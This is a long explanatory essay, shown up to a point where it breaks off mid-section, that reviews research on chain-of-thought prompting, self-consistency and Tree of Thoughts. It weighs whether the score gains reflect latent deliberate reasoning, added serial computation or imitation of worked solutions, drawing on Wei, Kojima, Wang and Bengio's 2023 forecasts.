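# Chain-of-Thought Prompting and Tree Search as Evidence of Deliberate Reasoning in Language Models

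## The 2023 claim that deliberate reasoning was within reach

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Researchers at Google introduced it in early 2022, and related methods followed within about a year and a half. In self-consistency, a program samples many chains of thought for one question and returns the most frequent final answer. In Tree of Thoughts, a program searches over partial solutions that the model proposes and rates. All three methods raised scores on problems that take several steps, in some cases fourfold or more, without changing the model itself.

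The size of the gains started an argument about whether language models could reason deliberately. Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2), and many people thought the quick, associative output of language models resembled System 1. Some researchers concluded that deliberate reasoning had been present in the models all along, or that engineers could add it within a few years. Others thought the models were imitating the appearance of solutions in their training text. The dispute matters for forecasts because prominent researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, thought deliberate reasoning was the main thing AI still lacked.

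### How a language model answers a question

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its developers train it on a very large body of text to predict each token from the ones before it. In the philosopher Daniel Rothschild's example, a trained model should give a high probability to "dog" after "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy". Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. Those weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so someone who types a question changes only the input. The prompt is that input, together with any instructions or examples around it.

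To produce text, the computer runs the prompt through the network's layers, which gives a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each run, called a forward pass, uses the same number of layers, so a comma gets roughly as much computation as the result of a hard sum. In *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* (2022), the pseudonymous forum writer porby pointed out that a single pass of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, does a large but limited amount of work, so there will always be some division problem with numbers too long for it to solve in one pass. The model's only memory from one pass to the next is the text so far.

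In his lecture slides, Jason Wei, the first author of the original chain-of-thought paper, asks the audience to pretend to be ChatGPT and immediately start typing an answer to a multiple-choice question: what is the square of ((8−2)×3+4)³/8? The choices include 1,483,492, 1,395,394 and 1,771,561. If the model answers directly, with no written steps, it has to choose a letter in a single forward pass. With a chain of thought, it can write 22, then 10,648, then 1,331, then 1,771,561, and each step needs only a short calculation on numbers already in the text.

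*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) expresses the difference in symbols. Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer and $p$ is the probability that the model assigns. Direct answering samples $y$ from $p(y \mid x)$. Chain-of-thought prompting first samples steps $z_1, \dots, z_n$, each from $p(z_i \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{i-1})$, and then samples the answer from $p(y \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_n)$. The model's weights are the same in both cases, but with chain-of-thought prompting the answer depends on the sampled steps as well as the question.

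### System 1 and System 2

Daniel Kahneman made the labels "System 1" and "System 2" famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), though he took them from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West. He used System 1 for thinking that is fast, effortless and associative, and System 2 for thinking that is slow, effortful and controlled. The word "system" is left over from theorists' early view, described in *Dual processes, dual virtues*, that the two kinds of thinking were so different that separate systems in the mind must produce them.

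Jonathan Evans and Stanovich later proposed a narrower version that distinguished types of process. As *Emotion Beyond Bias* summarizes it, a Type 1 process runs on its own and does not draw on working memory, the small store that holds what people are currently thinking about. A Type 2 process depends on working memory and supports hypothetical thinking, or thinking about what would follow if something were true. Experimenters can test this version by occupying people's working memory with a second task, which should change their performance on reasoning problems. *Understanding, fast and shallow* cites several experiments in which it did.

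The main criticism of the distinction is that the features on each list need not occur together. Together, the dual-process theories list more than twenty features for each type. Even six pairs of opposites allow 64 combinations, as *Dual Process Theory* points out, and a strict two-type theory requires that only two of them occur. Varga and Hamburger (2014), in *Beyond type 1 vs. type 2 processing*, cite Magda Osman's argument that the distinctions are matters of degree, not kind. There is also evidence that the fast process can respond to a problem's logical structure, producing "logical intuitions", so a correct answer to a logic problem does not show that anyone deliberated. Psychologists had not settled these questions by 2026. *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology* still lists it as an open question whether the features reflect coherent underlying systems.

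The problem is worse for language models. A chain of thought is sequential, explicit, verbal and slower than a direct answer. These are four of the features on the System 2 list, and a chain of thought would have all four even if its steps had no influence on the answer.

### A working definition

A more useful definition names things that an experimenter can look for. In this report, reasoning is deliberate if it holds intermediate results, considers alternatives, checks them, and bases the answer on the outcome. Evans and Stanovich assign the holding of results to working memory, and considering and checking alternatives is the function of hypothetical thinking. The last requirement matches the common view that Type 2 thinking intervenes to correct a first impulse. It also rules out rationalisation, as when a judge makes up her mind and then writes an opinion whose steps and objections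 have no effect on the verdict. The definition leaves out consciousness and felt effort because nobody knows how to measure either in a language model.

The three prompting methods meet this standard to different degrees. Wei's written-out sum contains intermediate results, and the answer probably depends on them, but the model doesn't consider or check any alternatives. Self-consistency produces many alternatives and counts them without examining any. Tree of Thoughts has all four marks if the model and the program around it are counted together. The model proposes and rates partial solutions, while the program stores them, discards the poor ones and selects where to search next. Much of the later disagreement is about whether the reasoning then belongs to the model.

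Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, adds a requirement in *Can Large Language Models Reason?* She writes that people usually take reasoning to require abstraction, so someone who can reason about addition can add any two numbers and can soon learn to do so in another base. A process could have all four marks and still work only on a narrow range of familiar problems, so whether it has them and how widely it works are best treated as separate questions.

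### What Bengio said in 2023, and on what grounds

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, publicly revised his forecasts in 2023. His fullest statement is the *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, posted in June as replies to an imagined sceptic. The sceptic objects that current systems lack fundamental pieces and that the gap may take decades or centuries to close. Bengio agreed that pieces were missing. He thought the models had captured intuitive, System 1 understanding, and that researchers were still working on System 2, which he said included reasoning, a world model, causality and uncertainty estimation.

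He allowed that this work might take many more decades, but thought it quite possible that the proposals for giving neural networks System 2 abilities would bring radically better performance in "a matter of a few years". His 95% confidence interval for superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks, was 5 to 20 years. Before ChatGPT and GPT-4, his range had been 20 to 100 years. Later in 2023, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he gave the same 5 to 20 years with 90% confidence for human-level AI. The change of target makes little difference in his view, because he expected machines built on the principles of human intelligence to become superhuman automatically. His reason was that digital computers calculate exactly and share what they have learned far faster than people can by talking.

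In the later essay he described how he changed his mind. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found incoherent output, which suggested to him that System 2 was still a long way off. Within a month or two, its general competence impressed him more than its lapses did. With GPT-4 he thought progress on System 2 abilities was apparent, although OpenAI had probably made no fundamental design changes and had only used more computing power and longer training or better data. In the FAQ he concluded that if scale alone had brought the models this far, minor algorithmic changes might close the remaining gap.

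Bengio's other reason was his own laboratory's work, where for more than two years he had been developing a new way to train large networks that might supply the missing abilities. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee in July that he and Yann LeCun believed aspects of reasoning were still missing, whereas Geoffrey Hinton thought the necessary ingredients were probably already known. Bengio added that his own work led him to think a breakthrough on the missing aspects could be close.

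That research programme had little to do with prompting. In early 2023, Bengio and Hu's *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* listed "smarter prompts" among the short-term remedies for factual errors, along with filters and better retrieval. For the long term, they wanted to separate two things that a language model combines. These were a compact world model, comparable to the few rules of Go, and a large inference machine, a network that learns to give answers consistent with the world model, as a champion's play is consistent with the rules. Training would do the slow searching in advance so that the finished machine could answer quickly. For this they used GFlowNets, a family of methods that build up a solution in small random steps. In *Yoshua Bengio wants neural nets that reason*, Bengio says that a thought can be converted into a sentence but is not the sentence itself,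 a distinction that bears on chains of thought because they consist of sentences.

He mentions prompting once in the later essay, when he warns that prompting or cheap fine-tuning could turn a harmless system to malicious ends. He also mentions AutoGPT, a script that runs GPT-4 in a loop, because it showed how easily anyone could turn a dialogue system into an agent with goals. In neither case does he argue that prompting had uncovered reasoning, so refuting the chain-of-thought evidence would not change his forecast.

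Bengio's surprise at two products was a good reason to widen the range of dates in his forecast, but a weaker reason to settle on 5 to 20 years. The promise of GFlowNets was also hard for outsiders to judge, since the applications he and Hu listed were in areas such as drug discovery and causal graphs, some distance from general reasoning. However, Bengio was using the estimate to argue for precaution, which requires only a serious possibility that the forecast is right.

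### Who did argue from prompting

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) comes close to stating the inference that Bengio did not make. Placing the phrase "Let's think step by step" before the answer raised one OpenAI model's score from 10.4% to 40.7% on a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Kojima and colleagues described such tasks as System 2 tasks. Because the same phrase helped on very different kinds of problem, they took it as a hint of "untapped" general abilities "hidden inside" the models. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Andy Matuschak noted that the chain-of-thought paper came 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, so people learned late that a publicly released model was much more capable than they had thought. He drew the safety lesson that testing a model before release might miss much of what it can do.

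A language model's token-by-token choices reminded Yao and colleagues of System 1, and they proposed adding a search procedure as a deliberate System 2. The procedure drew on ideas that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had explored in the 1950s. With it, GPT-4's score on a number puzzle rose from 4% to 74% without further training. Yao and colleagues made no forecast about human-level AI.

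The predictions with dates are in forum posts. In September 2022, before ChatGPT existed, porby argued that step-by-step text lets a model escape the fixed amount of work in each pass, called this a difference in kind, and wrote that "there may not need to be any other breakthroughs." The essay's median estimate for artificial general intelligence, about 2030, is also based on hardware sales and on how easily researchers were still finding improvements, so prompting is only part of the basis for it. Seth Herd, who had spent some twenty years studying how the brain directs its own thinking, wrote in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023) that GPT-4 was a better-than-human System 1. He thought scripts such as AutoGPT could supply the missing executive function by choosing goals, judging results and trying again. He expected no long delays, but he warned that attaching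 time units was very difficult and doubted that these additions alone would turn the models of the day into a dangerous AI.

*Thinking Out Loud, or Talking in Your Head?* (2023), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, suggests more boldly that human System 2 may itself be nothing more than internalized language. A model that writes notes to itself would then be doing roughly what people do when they deliberate. The paper's evidence is that a brain region active in speech is also active when people work through syllogisms. This falls well short of showing that System 2 is internalized language, since inner speech could accompany reasoning without carrying it out.

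### The inference in four premises

Put together from these writers, the argument runs as follows.

1. A cheap change outside the model, such as a fixed phrase or a search program, raised scores greatly.
2. The weights did not change, so the ability was already there.
3. The ability is deliberate reasoning.
4. Deliberate reasoning is the main missing part of human-level thought, so developers can add that part soon.

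None of the writers above asserted all four. Kojima and colleagues come close to asserting the first three, but not the fourth. Herd suspected that a language model by itself has no equivalent of executive function, which amounts to denying that the ability was already there, yet he still expected quick progress. So there are two claims, one that deliberate reasoning was latent in the models and another that it was easy to add.

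Hardly anyone disputes that the scores rose or that the change took little effort. *Scale, schlep, and systems* compares it to a teacher reminding pupils to show their work.

The inference from unchanged weights to an ability "already there" is less secure, because unchanged weights show only that the weights and the prompt together were enough. Someone who cannot multiply two four-digit numbers in her head may be able to do it on paper. Most people would say she knows how to multiply, because the paper only stores digits and she performs every operation. If a friend kept a list of her attempts, crossed out the bad ones and told her which to continue, her skills would still be the same, but it would be odd to credit her with the whole performance. A fixed phrase is like the paper, and a search program is much like the friend. Worked examples in a prompt are a third case, since they may teach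 the method as well as prompt its use.

Researchers commonly called the ability deliberate reasoning, and continued to do so. Plaat, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey*, describe chain-of-thought prompting as having demonstrated strong "System 2" abilities. Bellini-Leite (2024) is more guarded, calling both chain of thought and Tree of Thoughts strategies that "mimic" Type 2 reasoning. Some behavioural evidence supports the parallel. According to Antikythera's *Generality*, chatbots given tests that expose human biases tended to take the same shortcuts as people unless researchers used chain-of-thought prompting. But this evidence comes from the chatbots' answers, and the four marks concern the process behind them.

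The forecast needs the most evidence. Bengio's list of System 2 abilities included causal understanding and a sense of one's own uncertainty, and better scores on school mathematics are not evidence about either. The claim that the models could already reason is also hard to reconcile with the claim that reasoning was what they lacked. If GPT-3 could reason deliberately in 2020, something else must have kept it from human-level thought, and fixing that might take any length of time. Those who held that System 2 could be added from outside avoid this problem, but they have to show that the addition works beyond the puzzles it was designed for.

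### Four explanations of the gains

One explanation is that prompting released a latent ability, something the model could do with its existing weights but did not do under ordinary prompting. Getting a model to show such an ability is called elicitation. On this account, the weights already contained the procedure for Wei's sum, but direct answering kept the model from using it. Sampling the model many times without any special prompt should then occasionally produce correct solutions. Very different cues should bring out the same ability, and a little extra training should make it the default without teaching the model anything new. If the latent ability is general reasoning, the gains should also persist on problems unlike those in the training text.

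Another explanation is that writing added serial computation, in which each step needs the result of the one before. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Re: "Let's think step by step"* wrote that the method works because the model can use more serial compute on a problem, and that the words themselves matter little. The commenter therefore saw no reason to expect other prompts to have similar effects. If this explanation is right, the gain should grow with the number of dependent steps in a problem and vanish where one step is enough. Kojima and colleagues did find roughly no gain on two sets of simple arithmetic problems that need no multi-step calculation. If the model calculates with the numbers it writes, changing one midway should also change the answer. The explanation leaves open where the skill comes from, since more computation would not help a model that has no usable method for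 cubing a number.

Sceptics proposed that the model imitates familiar solution texts. Textbooks, answer keys and homework forums are full of worked problems. On this view, a request for steps makes the model continue a text of that kind, where a correct answer is more likely to follow than after a question alone. If so, the model should perform better on more familiar problems. Rewording a problem, adding an irrelevant fact or making it longer than the usual textbook case should lower performance, even when the method of solution stays the same. The model should also sometimes write fluent steps that do not lead to the answer it gives.

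For some of the methods, the gain may come from the outer program rather than the model. This explanation is weak for a fixed phrase, stronger for a vote over many samples, and strongest for tree search, where the designers also decide what counts as a step in each puzzle. If the program is responsible, the gain should shrink as experimenters remove its parts, and the same program should improve a weak model about as much as a strong one. The gain should also depend heavily on how well the program, or whatever it consults, distinguishes good partial solutions from bad ones.

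These explanations can all be true at once, and two of them, imitation and computation, are hard to separate. A model trained on thousands of long divisions from textbooks may reproduce the layout digit by digit and get the right quotient for numbers that appear nowhere in its training text. It has then both imitated a familiar kind of document and divided, because long division consists of filling in that layout correctly. Imitation and computation can be distinguished only on problems that the familiar layout doesn't fit.

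## Chain-of-thought prompting and what the worked examples contribute

Before 2022, people often prompted a language model with a few solved examples, each a question and its answer, followed by a new question. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the working to the examples. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, and the question is how many he has now. An ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11, before the new question, which is about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. With this prompt, the model answered 27. The chain-of-thought prompt shows the working before Roger's answer. He started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then wrote similar steps for the apples, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the correct answer, 9.

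Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) had already tried something similar on more formal tasks in *Show Your Work*. They trained models to add long numbers by writing each column's digit and carry into a "scratchpad" before the sum, because a model can compute only so much in a single forward pass. In one test without training, they put four examples in the prompt, and the share of polynomials the model evaluated correctly rose from 8.8% to 20.1%. Wei and colleagues did no training and used ordinary sentences instead of designing a layout for each task, as Nye and colleagues had.

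### Which problems and which models gained

Wei and colleagues' hardest mathematics test was GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems on which Kojima and colleagues also tried their phrase. Wei and colleagues wrote eight examples by hand. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (weights), solved 18% of the problems when the examples contained only answers and 57% when the same examples included steps. Two OpenAI models made similar gains. A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions went from 16% to 47%, and Codex, which was trained heavily on program code, went from 20% to 63%. *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought* (Wei and Zhou, 2022) gives PaLM's score as 58% because a calculator redid the arithmetic in the model's steps. The calculator added less than two points, so most of PaLM's remaining mistakes were not arithmetic errors.

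These scores are out of date, since current models answer nearly every GSM8K problem correctly. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) calls the set relatively simple. The old results are still useful for comparing prompts on the same model.

Chain-of-thought prompting helped most on problems that needed several steps. On a set of one-step word problems, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without it, and GPT-3 fell from 90.9% to 88.8%. On a set of multi-step problems from the same collection, GPT-3 rose from 33.8% to 91.7%. PaLM and GPT-3 had little room to improve on the one-step problems, but LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter Google model, had plenty and still gained only 3 points (73.2% to 76.2%), compared with 37 on the multi-step problems (7.6% to 44.9%). We would expect this pattern if writing out steps adds serial computation.

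Chain-of-thought prompting had mixed results outside mathematics. PaLM improved from 80.5% to 95.4% at judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible, but by less than 2 points on a set of everyday commonsense questions, where GPT-3 got 6 points worse. One toy task was to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". When prompted with worked examples that all used two-word names, PaLM solved almost all the two-word cases and 63% of the four-word cases, where direct answering failed. It could therefore apply the procedure to longer names than those in the prompt, though less reliably.

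Small models did not benefit from worked examples that included reasoning steps. With the steps added, GPT-3's 6.7-billion-parameter version dropped from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K, and LaMDA's 8-billion version dropped from 3.2% to 1.6%. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for a benefit at around 100 billion parameters, but this was approximate, since the 62-billion version of PaLM improved from 9.6% to 29.9% on the same benchmark.

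Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent chains of thought that made no sense. These models copied the form of the worked examples, so if a solution-like layout were enough to produce the gain, they should have gained too. The prompt also doesn't work like a calculator, which would help a weak model at least as much as a strong one.

To see how greater size helped, Wei and colleagues sorted 45 errors made by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. It had misunderstood the question in 20 of them and left out one step in 18. In one problem, someone cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. The model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while a larger PaLM converted the length to 48 inches and divided by 6 to get 8. The larger model corrected a good share of both kinds of error. A model needs some understanding of the question to write sensible reasoning steps.

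### What the models wrote

Wei and colleagues checked whether correct answers came with sound working by reading 50 of LaMDA's chains of thought that ended in the right answer on GSM8K. The logic and arithmetic were sound in 48. One of the two exceptions was a problem about 36 penguins, where a third go swimming and a third go into a cave. The model calculated that 12 were in the cave and gave 12 as the number left outside, which happens to be correct.

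"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" also examines 50 chains of thought that ended in a wrong answer. In 46% of these, the working was almost right, with only a calculation slip, a mixed-up number or one missing step. The other 54% had serious errors of understanding or coherence. So better steps went with correct answers, which makes it less likely that the steps had no bearing on the answer.

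However, LaMDA solved only about 14% of GSM8K, so the 50 correct chains come from the small share of problems it could solve. Lucky guesses are also rare when the answer can be any number, and Wei and colleagues warned that a model was much more likely to reach the right answer through faulty reasoning on multiple-choice and yes/no questions. Sound steps could also, in principle, accompany an answer the model reached in some other way. Wei and colleagues left open whether the network was "actually" reasoning.

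### Three controls

Compared with a direct answer, written steps set out the calculation, make the output longer, and bring up relevant facts. Wei and colleagues tested each of these differences with an altered prompt. LaMDA scored 6.5% on GSM8K with direct answers and 14.3% with full steps, so an altered prompt that kept whatever was useful about the steps should have scored close to 14%.

In the first control, the examples contained only an equation before the answer. LaMDA scored 5.4%, slightly below its score when answering directly. One problem describes a ping-pong player who scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. When prompted for only an equation, the model wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. With full steps, it worked out that 25% more than 4 is 5 and added the two halves to get 9. This counts against the idea that the model only needed to write down the arithmetic.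 On easier sets, where the equation comes directly from the question, equations alone gave much of the benefit, and on one set they gave nearly all of it (45.9%, against 46.6% with full steps and 40.1% with none). The words seem to matter when turning the story into arithmetic itself takes several steps.

The second control replaced the steps with a row of dots, one for each character of the equation, which let the model run more forward passes before it answered. LaMDA scored 6.4%, about the same as with direct answers. This is evidence against the simplest version of the computation explanation, that any extra tokens would help. It is not evidence against serial computation, because a dot records no result for the next step to use. The test is also rather weak, since the row of dots was usually much shorter than a full chain of thought and the models had never learned to use dots. Later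 work on filler tokens addressed this lack of training.

In the third control, the steps came after the answer. The prompt contained the same sentences, so if they helped by activating relevant knowledge, they should still have helped. LaMDA scored 6.1%. On the last-letter task it scored zero, against 77.5% with the steps before the answer. This counts against one version of the latent-ability explanation, in which the examples activate an existing ability and the model then answers directly. It also counts against a simple version of the imitation explanation, in which a prompt that looks like a textbook is enough to make correct answers more likely. Both explanations would need the model to write its own steps before answering.

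### A phrase in place of the examples

Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with the phrase "Let's think step by step". After the model wrote its steps, they prompted it again with the question, those steps and a cue such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number it produced as its answer. The instruction-following GPT-3's score on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, rose from 17.7% to 78.7%, and PaLM's rose from 25.5% to 66.1%.

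On GSM8K, worked examples improved GPT-3's accuracy only a little more than the phrase "Let's think step by step" did. The phrase alone raised accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight examples with direct answers raised it only to 15.6%, and eight with written steps raised it to 48.7%. The phrase therefore produced a gain about four fifths as large as the worked examples did, even though it contains no information about how to solve the problems. The proportion was about the same on MultiArith.

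Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 different openings on MultiArith. "First," scored 77.3%, almost as much as the full phrase, and "Let's think" scored 57.5%. "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5% and "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, both close to the score with no opening. So the opening has to lead the model to write out steps, but it doesn't have to mention thinking. Worked solutions often begin with "First," so its success fits the imitation explanation rather well, although the same cue could also trigger a latent ability.

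Some of the other gains in this work are less impressive than they look. On a set of yes/no questions, the phrase appeared to raise the score from 12.7% to 54.8%. The lower score is far worse than guessing, which suggests that the model often failed to give a yes or no in the expected form. When Kojima and colleagues changed the cue for direct answers to "The answer is", the score without the phrase rose to 54.3% and the gain almost disappeared. The same change moved the MultiArith and GSM8K baselines by 5 points or less, so the main results still hold.

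It is less clear how far back the ability goes. Kojima and colleagues report large gains for the original GPT-3 of 2020 as well as for the version trained to follow instructions. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in preliminary tests on the original model, worked examples gave little improvement over direct answers. If the second result is right, at least part of the ability discovered in 2022 came from training done after 2020. Later researchers dropped even the prompting phrase and looked for steps that a model produces without any cue.

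### Examples with bad reasoning

If a model learns how to reason from worked examples, bad reasoning in the examples should hurt its performance. Wang and colleagues tested this by rewriting the examples so that the final answers were still correct but the steps no longer justified them. In one example, Leah had 32 chocolates, her sister had 42, and they ate 35. The valid working adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to leave 39. The invalid version starts with the sister having 10 more chocolates than Leah, then adds 10 to 35 to get 45 and subtracts 6, a number with no basis in the problem, to reach 39.

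On a sample of 800 GSM8K problems, the instruction-following GPT-3 scored 15.4% with direct answers, 48.5% with worked examples that contained valid reasoning, and 39.5% with examples that contained invalid reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe the invalid examples as keeping over 80% of the performance, a figure based on total scores. The invalid examples kept about 73% of the gain over direct answering, so valid reasoning accounted for roughly a quarter of that gain.

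The model did not copy the bad logic in the invalid examples. When it reached a correct answer after seeing them, its own steps were almost always valid, and it made the same kinds of mistakes as it did with valid examples. The invalid examples also did not make it fail on a particular class of problem. Of the 196 problems that the model solved with only one of the two prompts, it solved 62 with the invalid examples.

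Other changes to the examples lowered the score much more. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the numbers and phrases within each example, so that later results came before the facts they depended on, the score fell to 23.1%. They also wrote examples in which the working had nothing to do with the question. For instance, they answered the chocolate question with working about how much longer Patricia needs to grow her hair, using different numbers. With these examples the score fell to 11.0%, which is worse than with no steps at all. Wang and colleagues read 20 of the model's outputs for this prompt and found that 15 were unrelated to the question, many of them about stock subjects such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses. In this respect the model had closely followed its examples, whose working was also unrelated to the question.

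Wang and colleagues repeated the tests on text-davinci-003 (an improved release of text-davinci-002, the instruction-following GPT-3), PaLM, and Flan-PaLM (PaLM with further training on many tasks). The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved. Scores are best compared within each row, since PaLM's score with valid steps is well below the 57% in Wei and colleagues' experiments.

| Model | Direct answers | Valid steps | Invalid steps | Shuffled steps | Irrelevant steps |
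|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 23.1 | 11.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 31.0 | 16.2 |
| PaLM | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 24.1 | 16.4 |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 64.2 | 64.5 |

A few months earlier, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, had altered the symbols, patterns and wording of examples one at a time. They worked mainly with the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, which scored 10.1% on GSM8K with direct answers and 27.4% with chain-of-thought prompting. When they replaced the numbers in the examples with Greek letters, the model still scored 25.7%. With false equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7, it scored 24.4%. But when they deleted the words and kept only the equations, the score fell to 10.0%, erasing the gain much as Wei and colleagues' equation-only control had. Changing the people and objects in the working, so that a question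 about Shawn's toys got an answer about Teddy's cookies, lowered the score to 16.6%.

Wang and colleagues objected that most of these changes were not really errors, because Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh had changed the questions to match. For example, a sum written in Greek letters is still valid. The objection doesn't apply to the false equations, which lowered the score by only 3 points.

The sports-plausibility task was an exception. Steps raised the score from 71.1% to 93.7%, but steps with wrong facts, such as assigning a basketball move to soccer, brought it down to 46.0%, slightly worse than guessing. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh suggest that the wrong facts confused the model about the task, which seems plausible. A word problem states its own task, so a false sum in an example does little to obscure it. In the sports task, the examples show that the model should compare the player's sport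 with the sport the action belongs to, and false facts make that comparison unreliable. So the model did use the content of the examples when the question alone left the method unclear.

Critics said the early results came from too few tasks, and easy ones. In response, *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) tested Codex on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average human. The prompt for each task included three examples, whose reasoning was rewritten to be illogical while the answers stayed correct. In one example from a task on logical expressions, "not not True" was reduced to "not True" on the grounds that English does not permit multiple negatives. Averaged over the tasks, Codex scored highest with valid reasoning in the examples, slightly lower with illogical reasoning, and lowest when prompted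 to answer directly.

"Close behind" is a weaker result than the "equivalent" in the title, and the ranking of the prompts varied considerably from task to task. Schaeffer and colleagues could also afford to test only one model and wrote only one set of illogical examples. By chance, however, they found that the published prompts for at least three of the tasks, which other researchers had written as valid examples, already contained mistakes. One gave (−61) × (−3) as 123. The original researchers confirmed the errors, which had not stopped the prompts from working.

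### Latent ability or a copied format

These experiments make it hard to believe that models learned the logic of school arithmetic from eight examples. But researchers drew nearly opposite conclusions from similar results. Wang and colleagues concluded that the models had gained much of their reasoning ability in pretraining, the initial training on text, and that the examples mainly showed them what form the output should take. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh thought that the steps showed the model which symbols to repeat and that the patterns served to "trick" it into forming sentences that resemble correct answers.

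Copying from the prompt can't be the full explanation. Wang and colleagues' invalid examples contained hardly any useful reasoning to copy, yet the model wrote valid steps, so the skill must have come from its weights. But a sceptic can accept this and still argue that the model wrote valid steps because it was imitating published solutions, most of which are valid.

*Position* (2025) develops this view for base models, which are trained only to predict text. Given "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner" and "Sam made dinner", such a model will conclude that Ann had lunch. This does not follow, and the paper argues that the model generates it through the same internal process as valid conclusions. On this account, training only for plausible wording does not aim at validity, so the model's correct conclusions are by-products and its invalid ones are not reasoning errors. This argument about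 the aim of training makes no distinctive prediction about scores on school mathematics, because where nearly all the training text reasons correctly, a model will write much the same steps whether or not it is sensitive to validity.

Flan-PaLM's extra training is known to have included written-out solutions to arithmetic and factual questions, the same kinds of task on which Wang and colleagues tested it. None of the damaged examples hurt it on GSM8K, including the irrelevant ones that sharply lowered the other models' scores, but it scored only 21.8% when the examples led it to answer directly. So a model trained on written solutions can gain a lot from writing steps while being insensitive to the logic of the examples, which is the pattern that people took as a sign of latent reasoning. This pattern shows that the model had the skill before the prompt, but not whether the skill is general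 or limited to well-practised kinds of problem. Wang and colleagues proposed using such tests to estimate how much a model already knows about a task.

If that is right, bad examples should do more damage on unfamiliar tasks. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, provide a test with GPT-3.5 and addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. With three clean worked examples, the model solved 46.4% of the problems. Zhou and colleagues then inserted wrong steps into the examples, such as base-10 sums that had no place in the calculation. With the most insertions, the score fell to 6.0%. This is far more damage than Wang and colleagues saw on GSM8K, even though the examples still contained every correct step.

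Distraction explains part of the loss, since inserting true but irrelevant facts, such as the names of the five oceans, at the same rate lowered the score to 26.6%. The other 20 points or so seem to come from the steps being wrong. The comparison with GSM8K is imperfect because the models and the type of damage differ as well as the task. Still, the difference in results is what one would expect if examples mostly set the format when a model already has a method, and teach it the method when it doesn't. It also limits what can be inferred from the GSM8K results about latent ability, because the models had met that kind of problem many times.

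Worked examples have since come to contribute even less. Cheng and colleagues compared prompts with and without examples on newer open models, and every prompt told the model to reason step by step. On GSM8K and the harder MATH set, examples added nothing for the stronger models. Replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference. Some of the earlier advantage of examples came from a scoring error. Standard software took the last number in the output as the answer, but models without examples often put the answer in a box and then wrote more, so the software marked correct answers wrong.

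Older models such as LLaMA2-7B still benefited from examples after Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring. Cheng and colleagues suspect that these models lacked reasoning patterns that newer ones had learned in training. One of the newer models that did best without examples had only 1.5 billion parameters, a size at which worked steps had lowered GPT-3's scores in 2022. The 100-billion-parameter threshold therefore reflected how developers trained models at that time, and better training could give smaller models much of the ability that had then required a large one.

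## What writing out steps adds to the model's computation

Written steps helped only when they came before the answer, partly because of how the network is designed. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all the tokens at once, computing a new set of numbers for each token from the previous layer's results for that token and the earlier ones. If every step of a calculation depends on the last, each layer can complete only a limited number of steps. A longer prompt gives each layer more tokens to work on but doesn't add any layers.

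Writing a token removes this limit because the next forward pass starts again at the first layer with the earlier result in its input. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe this as an increase in the network's "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the number of tokens the model writes.

### A coin and five cups

Suppose a coin starts heads up, and each step in a long list either flips it or leaves it alone. You can work out how the coin ends up by counting the flips instead of tracking it through every step, because it ends heads up whenever the number of flips is even. A network can count in parallel, so this problem does not really need written steps.

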